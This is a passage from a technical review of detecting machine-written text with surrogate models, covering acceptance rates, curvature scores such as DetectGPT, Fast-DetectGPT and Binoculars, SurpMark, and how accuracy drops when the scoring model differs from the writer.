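The chance of accepting the draft model's next token is the sum, over the vocabulary, of the smaller of the probabilities that the large model and the draft model assign to each token. This equals one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard result that *TVP* (2026) restates. If the large model's distribution is P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the draft model's is Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the chance of acceptance is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. Much like a surrogate, the draft model assigns probabilities to the next token after text that another model has written.

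Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, measured how often DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, accepted a draft model's proposed tokens on 500 mathematics problems. When the draft was a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, the expected acceptance was about 0.92 per token, and the target accepted an average of 3.94 of every five proposed tokens. When the draft was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the average was 2.67, which corresponds to about 0.80 per token if acceptance is equally likely at every position. Meng calls this pair "cross-family", but the two models share almost all their tokens and DeepSeek built the target on a Qwen model. Pairs with no common ancestry probably agree less.

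Agreement depended heavily on the type of token. Acceptance was at least 0.93 for both drafts on numbers and mathematical operators. On words such as "wait", "however" and "check", it was 0.79 for the same-family draft and 0.44 for the other. Reasoning often changes direction at these words, so the surrogate's probabilities may be least accurate at points that matter to a monitor. Length was less of a problem than token type, since acceptance over outputs of up to about 12,000 tokens was slightly higher in the second half than in the first.

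Felicio tested whether agreement between models on one text predicts their agreement on another. For 43 pairs of target and draft models, total variation on a fixed text predicted the acceptance rate on newly sampled answers to within about 1 per cent on average. The drafts were compressed copies of the target or smaller models from its family, and all the answers were to GSM8K problems, so the result may not hold for less closely related models or other subjects.

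### How far later training moves a base model

Many open models come in a base version, trained only to continue text, while most targets have had further training to follow instructions and reason. Researchers often measure the effect of this further training by checking whether the most probable token has changed. This test is cruder than acceptance, because two models that assign probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) to the same two tokens have different top choices but an acceptance rate of 98 per cent.

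*The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the test to models trained on reasoning and mathematics. The trained model writes its most probable token at each step, and the researchers look up that token's rank in the base model's distribution. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, 78.9 per cent of the tokens still ranked first in the base model and 5.5 per cent ranked below third. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good answers, changed the distribution less.

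In a 200-token answer, 5.5 per cent is 11 tokens. If the trained model gives each of them a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives each 0.001, those tokens alone make the base model's log-probability for the answer 68 nats lower than the trained model's. A surrogate can therefore agree with the target on almost every token and still badly underestimate the probability of the whole answer.

Reinforcement learning usually promotes tokens that were already likely under the base model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines only the positions where training had strongly changed the distribution. Even there, about 30 per cent of the trained model's top choices were also the base model's top choices, and more than 80 or 90 per cent, depending on the training method, were in the base model's top three. Agreement falls slightly as problems get harder. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection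 for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a base model with the reference model used in its training, and finds that the share of identical top choices fell from 93.1 to 90.8 per cent with increasing difficulty.

These figures describe training for reasoning. Chat training may shift different tokens, because it also changes a model's tone and teaches it to refuse some requests. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) cites earlier work reporting that instruction-tuned models differ from their base models most at the start of a response and less as it continues, because the text so far gives both models more context. Refusals usually show in the first few words, so a base model may be an especially poor surrogate for estimating how likely the target model was to refuse.

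### Closed targets

Only the developer can compute these distances for a target that hides its probabilities. A log-likelihood vector requires the target's log-likelihood for every text, and an acceptance rate requires its probability for every proposed token. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) uses the vectors to choose training data that moves a small model towards a target, and it starts by computing the target's log-likelihood for each text in a set.

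If the target and surrogate share a tokenizer, a monitor can use the target's text alone to count how often the target's token was the surrogate's most probable token. Like average surprise, this count also depends on how randomly the target samples. It falls when sampling is more random, so a low count does not prove that the distributions are far apart.

Distances among open models can therefore only guide the choice of surrogate. If the target is a fine-tuned version of a known open model, that model or a close relative is a sensible first choice. If the target has no known open relative, the distances between random pairs of models are a fairer comparison, although most models in the map have 1 to 13 billion parameters and date from before mid-2024. Choosing a surrogate from the same developer may also help, as it did for DeepSeek's base models, but outsiders cannot check whether Google's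 open Gemma models are closer than other open models to its proprietary Gemini models.

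## How do curvature scores work, and which errors of the surrogate do they cancel?

A low log-likelihood can mean that a human wrote the text or that its subject is unusual. Curvature scores are meant to separate the two by comparing the text with nearby alternatives under the same surrogate. If an odd subject or a weakness of the surrogate lowers the log-likelihoods of the text and its alternatives by the same amount, the score doesn't change. The comparison doesn't cancel errors in the relative log-likelihoods that the surrogate assigns to different alternatives.

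### Comparing a text with its rewrites

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, get the alternatives by rewriting the text. Their program hides randomly chosen two-word spans until 15 per cent of the words are missing, and T5, a model trained to fill gaps, supplies new words. It does this about 100 times and scores each rewrite. If S is the scoring model, the DetectGPT score of a text *x* is:

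d(*x*) = log S(*x*) − average of log S(rewrite)

Mitchell and colleagues hypothesize that rewriting machine text usually lowers its log-likelihood, because the model tends to generate wording to which it assigns a high probability. They expect that rewriting human text may lower or raise its log-likelihood. They also divide d by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-likelihoods, which typically raised the AUROC by about 0.02.

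Suppose the surrogate's log-likelihood for an unusual surname is 5 nats too low. The surname stays in about 85 per cent of the rewrites, so their average log-likelihood is 4.25 nats too low. If we ignore the surname's effect on later words, only 0.75 nats of the error remain in the score.

The name "curvature" comes from picturing each text as a point in a landscape whose height is log-likelihood. The Hessian is the matrix of a function's second derivatives, and its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the curvature along each axis. At a peak, the trace is negative because the landscape slopes downhill in every direction.

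Hutchinson's estimator finds the trace from random steps. If the components of a step *z* are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then *z*ᵀH*z* averages to the trace of H. For a smooth function *f*, one step forward and one step back give an approximation to this quantity:

*z*ᵀH*z* ≈ *f*(*x* + *z*) + *f*(*x* − *z*) − 2*f*(*x*)

If steps forward and back are equally likely, *f*(*x* + *z*) and *f*(*x* − *z*) have the same average, so:

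*f*(*x*) − average of *f*(*x* + *z*) ≈ −½ trace(H)

The left-hand side is the DetectGPT score when the function is log S and the steps are rewrites. A high score therefore suggests that the text is near a peak of log S.

For text, this is an interpretation, not a proof. Words are discrete, so Mitchell and colleagues treat T5's rewrites as small steps in a space of meanings and assume that those steps are symmetric. There is some indirect support for this, because detection was poor when random words filled the gaps and improved with larger versions of T5, as one would expect if the rewrites need to stay close in meaning. But anyone can compute the score and test it directly, whether or not the geometry is right.

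### Comparing each token with its alternatives

DetectGPT is slow because the scoring model has to process every rewrite. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by leaving the text as it is and considering other tokens that could have appeared at each position. On news articles from five models, this took about 4 minutes, compared with 22 hours for DetectGPT.

Fast-DetectGPT uses a *sampling model*, which proposes the alternatives, and a *scoring model*, which provides the log-probabilities. They can be the same model. If they differ, they need the same vocabulary. The algorithm is:

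1. Run the text once through each model and record both distributions over the next token at every position.
2. At every position, draw 10,000 alternative tokens from the sampling model's distribution. The preceding tokens are always those of the original text.
3. Add up the scoring model's log-probabilities along each of the 10,000 sequences of alternatives.
4. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these sums.
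5. Subtract μ from the log-likelihood of the actual text, divide by σ, and label the text "machine" if the result is above a threshold.

The sequences of alternatives don't read as sentences, because each token ignores the other alternatives. This independence makes the method fast, and it also makes the random draws unnecessary. Write A_j(*v*) and S_j(*v*) for the probabilities that the sampling and scoring models give token *v* at position *j*. Then the exact values are:

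μ_j = Σ_v A_j(*v*) log S_j(*v*), and μ = Σ_j μ_j

σ² = Σ_j [ Σ_v A_j(*v*) (log S_j(*v*))² − μ_j² ]

score = (log S(*x*) − μ) / σ

Bao and colleagues found that the exact version was almost equally accurate and about 10 per cent faster.

When one model is used for both roles, −μ_j is its entropy at position *j*. The numerator is then the log-likelihood of the text plus the sum of the entropies, so each token contributes the entropy at its position minus its surprise. In the first section's example sentence, "kettle" had a surprise of 6.2 nats. If the surrogate's entropy at that position was 6.0 nats, the word lowers the numerator by only 0.2.

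The same subtraction can rescue a comparison between subjects. The figures in this table are invented, in nats per token:

| Text | Surprise | Surrogate's entropy | Entropy minus surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, routine subject | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Human, routine subject | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Machine, unusual subject | 2.8 | 3.0 | +0.2 |
| Human, unusual subject | 3.1 | 3.0 | −0.1 |

The machine text on the unusual subject looks more human than the human text on the routine subject if we judge only by surprise. After the subtraction, both machine texts score higher than both human texts.

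In Bao and colleagues' matched tests, entropy alone did no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.50, while log-likelihood reached 0.87 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.99. Adding entropy to the score helps because it predicts how surprising the next token should be. For ChatGPT news articles, this reduced the standard deviation of the token scores from 2.19 to 1.63. Dividing by σ raised the AUROC by only 0.002, but it made scores from different models and datasets easier to compare.

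A curvature score compensates for a surprising token only where the surrogate was uncertain. The overconfident surrogate from the second section has an entropy of only 0.11 nats. If the target produces one of the two tokens that this surrogate rates as unlikely, the score falls by 4.5 nats, and no correction for difficulty offsets this.

### Dividing instead of subtracting

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem of unusual subjects with a prompt that asks for a few sentences about an astrophysicist capybara. GPT-4's answer has a low likelihood when a detector scores it without the prompt. Its surprisal averaged 2.20 nats per token under the paper's scoring model, well above the average for human text.

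Binoculars handles this by dividing the text's surprise by an expected surprise. The two models are called the observer and the performer. Hans and colleagues' printed formula and their description of it disagree about which model's predictions to average, but *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of detectors on disaster-related social media posts, sets out what the released code does. The performer scores the text, and the observer's probabilities weight the performer's log-probabilities for the alternatives:

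Binoculars score = Σ_j log S_j(*x_j*) / Σ_j Σ_v A_j(*v*) log S_j(*v*)

Here S is the performer, by default Falcon-7B-Instruct, and A is the observer, the base model Falcon-7B. Binoculars divides log S(*x*) by μ, the same quantity that Fast-DetectGPT subtracts from it. Hans and colleagues call μ, expressed per token with its sign reversed, the log cross-perplexity.

Low Binoculars scores indicate machine text, and the default threshold is 0.901. The capybara answer scored 0.73, which implies an expected surprise of about 3.0 nats per token. Its actual surprise was 2.20, which is high for text in general but lower than expected for this answer.

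With two models, the expected surprise is the observer's entropy plus the KL divergence between observer and performer. The baseline therefore rises where the observer is uncertain and where even two closely related models disagree, so surprise at those positions counts for less. Fast-DetectGPT gets the same benefit by using separate sampling and scoring models. Neither method can correct an error that both models share.

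Memorised text is one such case. Hans and colleagues tried eleven famous texts on Binoculars, and three scored on the machine side, including the US Constitution, which was well on that side at 0.76. The score works as designed, since a language model is likely to produce these texts, but the label "machine" is still wrong because humans wrote them.

### The three-token example over 200 tokens

The example from the second section shows what standardising does to a mismatched surrogate. Suppose one model does both the sampling and the scoring. Under Q, the surrogate's entropy is 1.030 nats and the target's text has an average surprise of 0.887, so each token adds 0.143 on average, which comes to 28.5 over 200 tokens. The standard deviation is 0.365 for one token and 0.365 × √200 = 5.16 for 200 tokens. The average score is therefore 28.5 / 5.16, or about 5.5.

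| Model used for sampling and scoring | Average score, target's text | Average score, human text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (the target itself) | 0 | −10.3 | 10.3 |
| Q | +5.5 | −3.6 | 9.1 |
| Overconfident surrogate | −28.3 | −58.6 | 30.3 |
| Q′ | −15.8 | −7.1 | −8.7 |

Replacing P with Q cuts the gap in average log-likelihood by more than half but the standardised gap by only 12 per cent, because σ under Q is about half what it is under P. The overconfident surrogate's gap of 30 looks better than it is, because the actual scores vary more than three times as much as that surrogate's σ implies.

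The order still reverses under Q′, which gives higher probability to the tokens that are less likely under the target. Subtracting an average cannot correct this. Every position in this example has the same distribution, so μ and σ are the same for all 200-token texts, and the curvature score ranks them exactly as log-likelihood does. The score can improve on log-likelihood only when some contexts are harder to predict than others, as in real text.

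The scores also have no common threshold across surrogates. A threshold of −5 separates human texts from the target's texts well under P. Under Q it would label nearly all the human texts "machine", and under the other two surrogates it would miss nearly all the target's texts.

### Why exact samples score zero

Under P, the target's own text scores zero on average, and this holds for real language models too. At each position, μ_j is the average log-probability of a token drawn from the sampling model's distribution. If the text's own token was drawn from that distribution, its log-probability also averages μ_j, so the expected numerator, summed over positions, is zero however hard the text is to predict. When the sampling and scoring models differ, this still holds for exact samples from the sampling model.

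We might expect human text to score clearly below zero, as it does under P. With a well-trained surrogate it usually doesn't, and the reason lies in another exact property of the one-model score. To sharpen a distribution, raise every probability to a power *b* greater than 1 and rescale, which is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/*b*. The rate at which the text's log-likelihood changes as *b* rises from 1 is:

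log S(*x*) − μ

This is the Fast-DetectGPT numerator. A positive score therefore means the text would be more likely under a slightly sharper surrogate, and a negative score means it would be more likely under a slightly flatter one. In the example, squaring Q's probabilities and rescaling them gives about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11), which is nearly equal to P, so the target's text scores well above zero.

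Training raises a language model's log-likelihood on human text. Once neither sharpening nor flattening its predictions would raise that likelihood further, the score's numerator averages zero on text like the training data. Published results agree with this. Human texts typically have Fast-DetectGPT scores near 0 in Bao and colleagues' plots. Their average Binoculars scores are near 1, where actual and expected surprise are equal.

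Human text and exact samples from a well-trained surrogate both score about zero on average, so a one-model curvature score can barely distinguish them. Binoculars has the same weakness. Text sampled exactly from its observer, Falcon-7B, would score close to 1 and be classified as human. Machine text gets positive curvature scores only if it comes from a sharper distribution than the surrogate's. The operator may have lowered the temperature or excluded unlikely tokens, or the target model may itself be sharper.

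Small changes in how tokens are sampled are enough to raise the score. Drawing 200 tokens from P at a temperature of 0.8 instead of 1 raises their average score under P from 0 to +2.2. Keeping the temperature at 1 but never drawing the third token raises it to +3.4.

Bao and colleagues report typical machine scores of about 3. Since σ is the standard deviation for exact samples, long texts drawn exactly from the model would score above 3 only about once in 700 times. The high scores are easy to explain for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Bao and colleagues set the temperature to 0.8, which favours likelier tokens, and they suspect that chat training had already shifted probability in the same direction. The surrogates were older base models without that training.

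The open models' scores are more puzzling, because with matched scoring, raw samples should average 0, not 3. Bao and colleagues don't state how they sampled from these models in the main experiments. Mitchell and colleagues write that they sampled from the raw distribution at temperature 1, and Bao and colleagues probably did the same, because log-likelihood had almost the same average AUROC (0.87) in both papers for the same five models and three datasets.

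Truncation probably explains the positive scores. When Bao and colleagues allowed only the 30 likeliest tokens at each position, the AUROC of log-likelihood was 0.923, and with 40 tokens it was 0.895. Extending the trend to 50 tokens gives about 0.87, which matches the main experiments. Fifty was for years the default cut-off in Transformers, the software most researchers use to run open models. If nobody changed that setting, the "raw" samples lacked most of their unlikely tokens. This explanation is an inference from the numbers.

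A later measurement is consistent with this. Han, Xu and Cai (2026), in *When Less is More*, sampled news articles from Falcon-7B with its default settings and scored them with the same model. The average surprise was about 0.35 nats per token below the entropy, whereas exact sampling would have given no difference. For human articles, the difference was less than 0.01.

The expected score of zero also depends on the surrogate having the same context as the target. If the monitor lacks the prompt, the target's text comes from a different distribution than the one the surrogate uses to score it, even if the two models have identical weights. An unusual prompt can then push the score below zero, because text that is likely given the prompt can be unlikely without it.

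DetectGPT is an exception because its alternatives come from T5. Exact samples can score above zero if T5's replacements are less likely under the scoring model than the original words. The rewrites would have the same distribution as the originals, and the average score would be zero, only if T5 filled each gap exactly as the scoring model would, given the rest of the text.

### Tokens that the surrogate was sure about

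Han and colleagues study a simplified score, the entropy gap:

entropy gap = average of (surprise − entropy) over the tokens

This is the one-model Fast-DetectGPT numerator divided by the number of tokens, with the sign reversed and no σ. Lower values now indicate machine text. They compared the gap at positions where the surrogate was most and least certain, on news articles:

| Text and surrogate | Gap at the 20% of positions with lowest entropy | Gap at the 20% with highest entropy |
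|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Falcon-7B, scored by itself | −0.03 | −0.82 |
| Falcon-7B, scored by GPT-J | 0.29 | −0.58 |
| GPT-4o, scored by GPT-J | −0.05 | −0.32 |

Nearly all the evidence of machine authorship comes from positions where the surrogate was uncertain. Surprise is never negative, so a token can lower the gap (surprise minus entropy) by no more than the entropy at its position. Where the entropy is 0.1 nats, a correct prediction lowers the gap by at most 0.1 nats, while a confident error can raise it by several. When GPT-J scored Falcon's text, such errors made the low-entropy tokens look more human than real human text.

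Han and colleagues therefore tried discarding the tokens where the surrogate was most confident. They ranked positions by the total probability the surrogate gave its ten most likely tokens, and dropped the top half. With GPT-2-XL as the surrogate and five older open models as targets, the average AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.93. With matched scoring, it hardly changed. The same step lowered the AUROC for newer targets. It fell from 0.82 to 0.79 for GPT-4-Turbo and from 0.88 to 0.84 for GPT-4o, and also fell for Claude-4, DeepSeek-V4 and Gemini-2.5. The newer targets' low-entropy tokens are less misleading, so discarding them mostly makes the average noisier.

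To explain the difference, Han and colleagues sort tokens into ten groups by entropy and measure how much average surprise rises with entropy. A slope of 1 means that the two rise by the same amount. The slope was 0.97 for human text, 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for Falcon-7B, and they attribute Falcon's low slope to poor calibration in weaker models. But text sampled from a model's unmodified distribution and scored by the same model would have a slope of 1 however weak the model was, because average surprise would equal entropy in every group. Falcon's slope was 0.81 even when it scored its own text, so the sampling settings probably explain much of the shortfall. Truncation would lower the slope because it removes the most tokens where the distribution has a long tail.

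The choice of surrogate matters less to this pattern. Han and colleagues tried four other surrogates on answers from the Reddit forum ELI5. With each one, dropping 30 per cent of tokens helped with text from GPT-J and hurt with text from GPT-4-Turbo. A monitor for a current commercial model should probably keep all the tokens.

### Transitions between levels of surprise

The scores so far add up per-token values without regard to their order. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, use the order. They observed that a very predictable token is more likely to come right after a highly surprising one in machine text than in human text. Their detector, SurpMark, measures this pattern with a surrogate and two collections of reference texts, one human-written and one machine-written.

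First, the surrogate computes the surprise of every token in the references. The *k*-means clustering algorithm then divides these values into a few levels, usually six or seven, from "predictable" to "highly surprising". For each reference collection, SurpMark counts how often each level follows each other level and turns the counts into a table of transition probabilities. It makes a similar table for the text under test, using the same levels.

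The score compares the test table M_T with the machine table M_P and the human table M_R:

score = GJS(M_P, M_T) − GJS(M_R, M_T)

GJS, the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a weighted sum of each table's KL divergence from the weighted average of the two tables. The sum and the average use the same weights, which are proportional to the lengths of the reference and test texts. A negative score means the text is closer to the machine references. Chen and Khisti prove that if each level depends only on the one before, the score equals a log-likelihood ratio between the two explanations, divided by the length of the test text.

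Looking further back adds little, since knowing the level two tokens earlier reduced uncertainty about the next level by less than 0.01 bits per token. Including that earlier level also multiplies the number of transitions to estimate. With six levels there are 36 transitions between neighbours but 216 sequences of three, and a test text may have only 100 to 200 tokens. Chen and Khisti's analysis suggests that the number of levels should grow with the fifth root of the reference length, so doubling the number of levels would take about 32 times as much reference text.

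Token order matters most for recent models. For news text from GPT-5-chat, human and machine transitions between surprise levels diverged about 30 times as much as their overall distributions of surprise. The ratio was about four on Wikipedia passages and close to one for the older GPT-J. When Chen and Khisti removed the transitions from SurpMark and compared only how often each level occurred, its AUROC on GPT-5-chat news text fell from 0.84 to 0.56.

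SurpMark can also tolerate an error that makes the curvature scores fail. It compares a text with human and machine references scored by the same surrogate, so it doesn't assume that machine text is less surprising than human text. In the three-token example with Q′ as the surrogate, the machine references would show the same high levels of surprise as the target's text. SurpMark would therefore classify the text correctly, even though the tokens are independent and their order carries no information.

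In exchange, the monitor needs examples of machine writing, which DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars do not require for scoring. Chen and Khisti used 300 texts of each kind in their main tests. The reference texts can be on a different subject from the text being tested. For Yelp reviews, the AUROC was 0.90 with other reviews as references, 0.88 with stories and 0.85 with research papers.

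## How much accuracy is lost when the surrogate is not the model that wrote the text?

In published tests, detectors lost anywhere from almost none to most of their accuracy when a surrogate replaced the target. Bao and colleagues reported that Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.968, while Sun and colleagues found a fall from 0.94 to 0.71. The loss depends on the two models, the score and how randomly the target samples. The studies also report conflicting results for some of the same models, and their published settings explain only part of the difference.

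### Tests on older open models

Mitchell and colleagues ran a small test of DetectGPT with three open models: GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-J. Each model wrote texts and scored the texts of all three. The texts continued openings from three datasets: BBC news articles (XSum), Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and stories from a Reddit forum (WritingPrompts). Detection worked best when a model scored its own text. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better surrogates on average than GPT-J, although GPT-J is the largest of the three, with 6 billion parameters.

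Bao and colleagues used the same three datasets and five targets: GPT-2, OPT-2.7B, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. In the cross-model tests, GPT-Neo scored the text for both methods, and Fast-DetectGPT used GPT-J as its sampling model. Because GPT-Neo was also a target, it scored its own text in one of the five results, so the last column below excludes that target.

| Method | Scoring | Average AUROC, five targets | Average without GPT-Neo's text |
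|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | Matched | 0.955 | 0.949 |
| DetectGPT | GPT-Neo | 0.874 | 0.847 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Matched | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | GPT-J and GPT-Neo | 0.968 | 0.960 |

Using a surrogate roughly triples the errors of both DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT. In the last column, the share of wrongly ranked pairs (one minus the AUROC) rises from 5.1 to 15.3 per cent for DetectGPT and from 1.3 to 4.0 per cent for Fast-DetectGPT. The rise in percentage points is much smaller for Fast-DetectGPT, mostly because it makes fewer errors to begin with.

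These targets were also fairly easy ones for the surrogates. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX come from the research group EleutherAI, which trained all three on the Pile, and OPT's training data includes the Pile too. When Bao and colleagues added four more targets, the losses were larger. These are averages over the three datasets:

| Target | Matched | GPT-J and GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 7 billion parameters | 0.994 | 0.942 |
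| OPT, 13 billion | 0.986 | 0.939 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 0.936 | 0.809 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.935 | 0.789 |

On news articles alone, the surrogates' AUROC was 0.73 for Llama and 0.70 for Llama 2. Bao and colleagues suspect that the surrogates' training data had too little in common with the targets'. That explanation fits BLOOM better than it fits the Llama models. BLOOM's developers trained it on a separate collection of texts, and its share of wrongly ranked pairs rose tenfold, from 0.6 to 5.8 per cent, when a surrogate did the scoring. For the Llama models the share roughly tripled, as it had for the original targets. Llama's text was harder to detect even with matched scoring, so the same proportional increase in errors reduced accuracy more.

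The loss nearly disappears when the target rarely samples unlikely tokens. Top-*p* sampling draws each token from the smallest set of top candidates whose combined probability reaches a chosen level. At a level of 0.96, Fast-DetectGPT's average for the original five targets was 0.998 with matched scoring and 0.993 with the surrogates. At a temperature of 0.8, both averages were above 0.998. A surrogate that performs almost perfectly on such text may do much worse on text generated at a higher temperature.

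The choice of score can matter more than whether the scoring model matches the target. GPT-3 is a useful case because its interface could once score any text, so researchers could compare matched and cross-model scoring on a large commercial model. The datasets were news, stories and answers to biomedical questions:

| Score | Scoring model | Average AUROC on GPT-3's text |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | GPT-3 | 0.76 |
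| Log-likelihood | GPT-Neo | 0.75 |
| DetectGPT | GPT-3 | 0.85 |
| DetectGPT | GPT-Neo | 0.78 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | GPT-J and GPT-Neo | 0.87 |

Log-likelihood detection lost almost no accuracy on average when a surrogate replaced GPT-3, and on news the surrogate did better (0.83 against 0.76). Fast-DetectGPT with two small surrogates slightly outperformed DetectGPT with the target's own probabilities. The figures that use GPT-3's own probabilities come from an earlier experiment by Mitchell and colleagues. Each dataset had only about 150 texts of each kind, so differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

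For later closed models, researchers usually have no matched result to compare with, so they can report how well a surrogate detects the text but not how much accuracy it loses. GPT-J and GPT-Neo averaged 0.96 on text from ChatGPT and 0.91 on text from GPT-4. DetectGPT, with GPT-Neo as its scoring model, reached 0.82 on ChatGPT text and 0.62 on GPT-4 text.

Surrogates can score well on average and still make many errors. They did especially well on stories, detecting 87 per cent of ChatGPT's at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. But detecting 89 per cent of GPT-4's stories required a false-positive rate of nearly 10 per cent, even though the AUROC was 0.96.

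### The nine-by-nine matrix

Sun and colleagues tested many more combinations. Nine open models each continued 500 BBC articles from their first 30 tokens, using top-*p* sampling at 0.96. Every model then scored the texts of all nine, along with 500 human originals. These are the AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT, with matched scoring in bold:

| Writer | GPT-J | GPT-Neo | GPT-NeoX | GPT-2 XL | OPT-2.7B | Falcon-7B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-3B | gpt-oss-20b |
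|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | **0.98** | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.58 | **0.99** | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| GPT-NeoX | 0.84 | 0.57 | **0.97** | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.64 | **0.99** | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.58 | **0.98** | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
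| Falcon-7B | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.50 | **0.96** | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | **0.97** | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-3B | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | **0.96** | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 | **0.68** |

Matched scoring gave the best result for eight of the nine writers. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, an open model, which detected its own text with an AUROC of only 0.68. Five of the other eight models detected that text better. OpenAI trained it to reason and to answer in a chat format, so its probabilities may be poorly suited to continuing news articles. A monitor therefore can't assume that the target's own probabilities will make the best detector.

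Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other scores. Two use a token's rank, its position when the surrogate's vocabulary is sorted by probability.

| Score | Average AUROC, matched | Average AUROC, cross-model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Rank | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Logarithm of rank | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Entropy | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.94 | 0.71 |

For log-likelihood, the cross-model average is below 0.5, so the surrogates usually assigned higher likelihoods to human articles than to machine-written ones. The imaginary surrogate Q′ in the three-token example had the same fault.

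Sun and colleagues' matrix contradicts their claim that related models, such as GPT-Neo and GPT-J, make good surrogates for each other. GPT-Neo has an AUROC of 0.61 on GPT-J's text, and GPT-J has 0.58 on GPT-Neo's. The six cross-model pairs among EleutherAI's three models average 0.65, compared with 0.72 for the other 66 cross-model pairs. Some of the best results come from models with no obvious connection, such as 0.95 for Qwen-3B on GPT-Neo's text and 0.93 for gpt-oss-20b on GPT-J's.

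### Why the two studies of Fast-DetectGPT disagree

The low scores for EleutherAI's models are also hard to reconcile with Bao and colleagues' experiments, which included a test on the same news dataset with the same top-*p* setting. GPT-Neo is the scoring model in every column here:

| Writer | DetectGPT, Bao and colleagues | Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-J as sampling model, Bao and colleagues | Fast-DetectGPT, Sun and colleagues |
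|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.940 | 0.995 | 0.68 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.944 | 0.986 | 0.86 |
| GPT-J | 0.937 | 0.986 | 0.61 |
| GPT-NeoX | 0.921 | 0.978 | 0.57 |

Chance can't explain differences this large, because with 500 texts of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 is less than 0.02. A general fault in one team's code is also unlikely, because the two studies' results agree when GPT-Neo scores its own text.

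The most obvious difference is that Sun and colleagues appear to have used one surrogate at a time for both sampling and scoring, while Bao and colleagues combined GPT-J with GPT-Neo. As with Binoculars, surprise counts for less where the two models disagree, so the score of a text by GPT-J drops little for words that are likely under GPT-J but not under GPT-Neo. This adjustment isn't possible with GPT-Neo alone. It should also help with text by GPT-NeoX, to the extent that GPT-NeoX and GPT-J differ from GPT-Neo in similar ways.

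Some evidence suggests that a second model helps with older open targets. With GPT-2 XL, the one-model score that Han and colleagues tested averaged 0.85 on five of these targets before they discarded any tokens. That average is between the two studies' results. But a second model is not always necessary. On GPT-3's text, Bao and colleagues got 0.85 with GPT-J in both roles and 0.87 with GPT-J and GPT-Neo. On ChatGPT text that a paraphrasing program had rewritten, the one-model and two-model versions both scored 0.87.

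The number of models also doesn't explain the scores in the DetectGPT column. DetectGPT used only GPT-Neo's probabilities and T5's rewrites, and it is usually the weaker method. It still scored at least 0.92 on text from the four other models, for which Sun and colleagues' results with GPT-Neo range from 0.57 to 0.86.

Sampling settings and data explain little of the difference between the two studies' results. Top-*p* sampling should have made Sun and colleagues' texts easier to detect, since it raised Bao and colleagues' result for GPT-J's news articles from 0.93 to 0.99. Both studies also used 30-token openings from the same news dataset.

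Some of the difference may come from details that are unclear in the papers. Sun and colleagues' descriptions conflict in places. The list of models in their appendix has Llama-3-8B where the matrix has gpt-oss-20b, and a bar chart puts Fast-DetectGPT's cross-model average at 0.74 instead of 0.71. Other studies support their broad finding that the choice of surrogate matters, but a single cell in the matrix isn't enough evidence for a monitor to choose a surrogate.

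### Picking the best surrogate with hindsight

Sun and colleagues also ran Fast-DetectGPT on MIRAGE, a collection of texts from commercial and open models, including Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. The average AUROC over all surrogates and targets was 0.65, but the best surrogates averaged 0.93 and the worst 0.47. For DeepSeek's text, the AUROC ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 depending on the surrogate.

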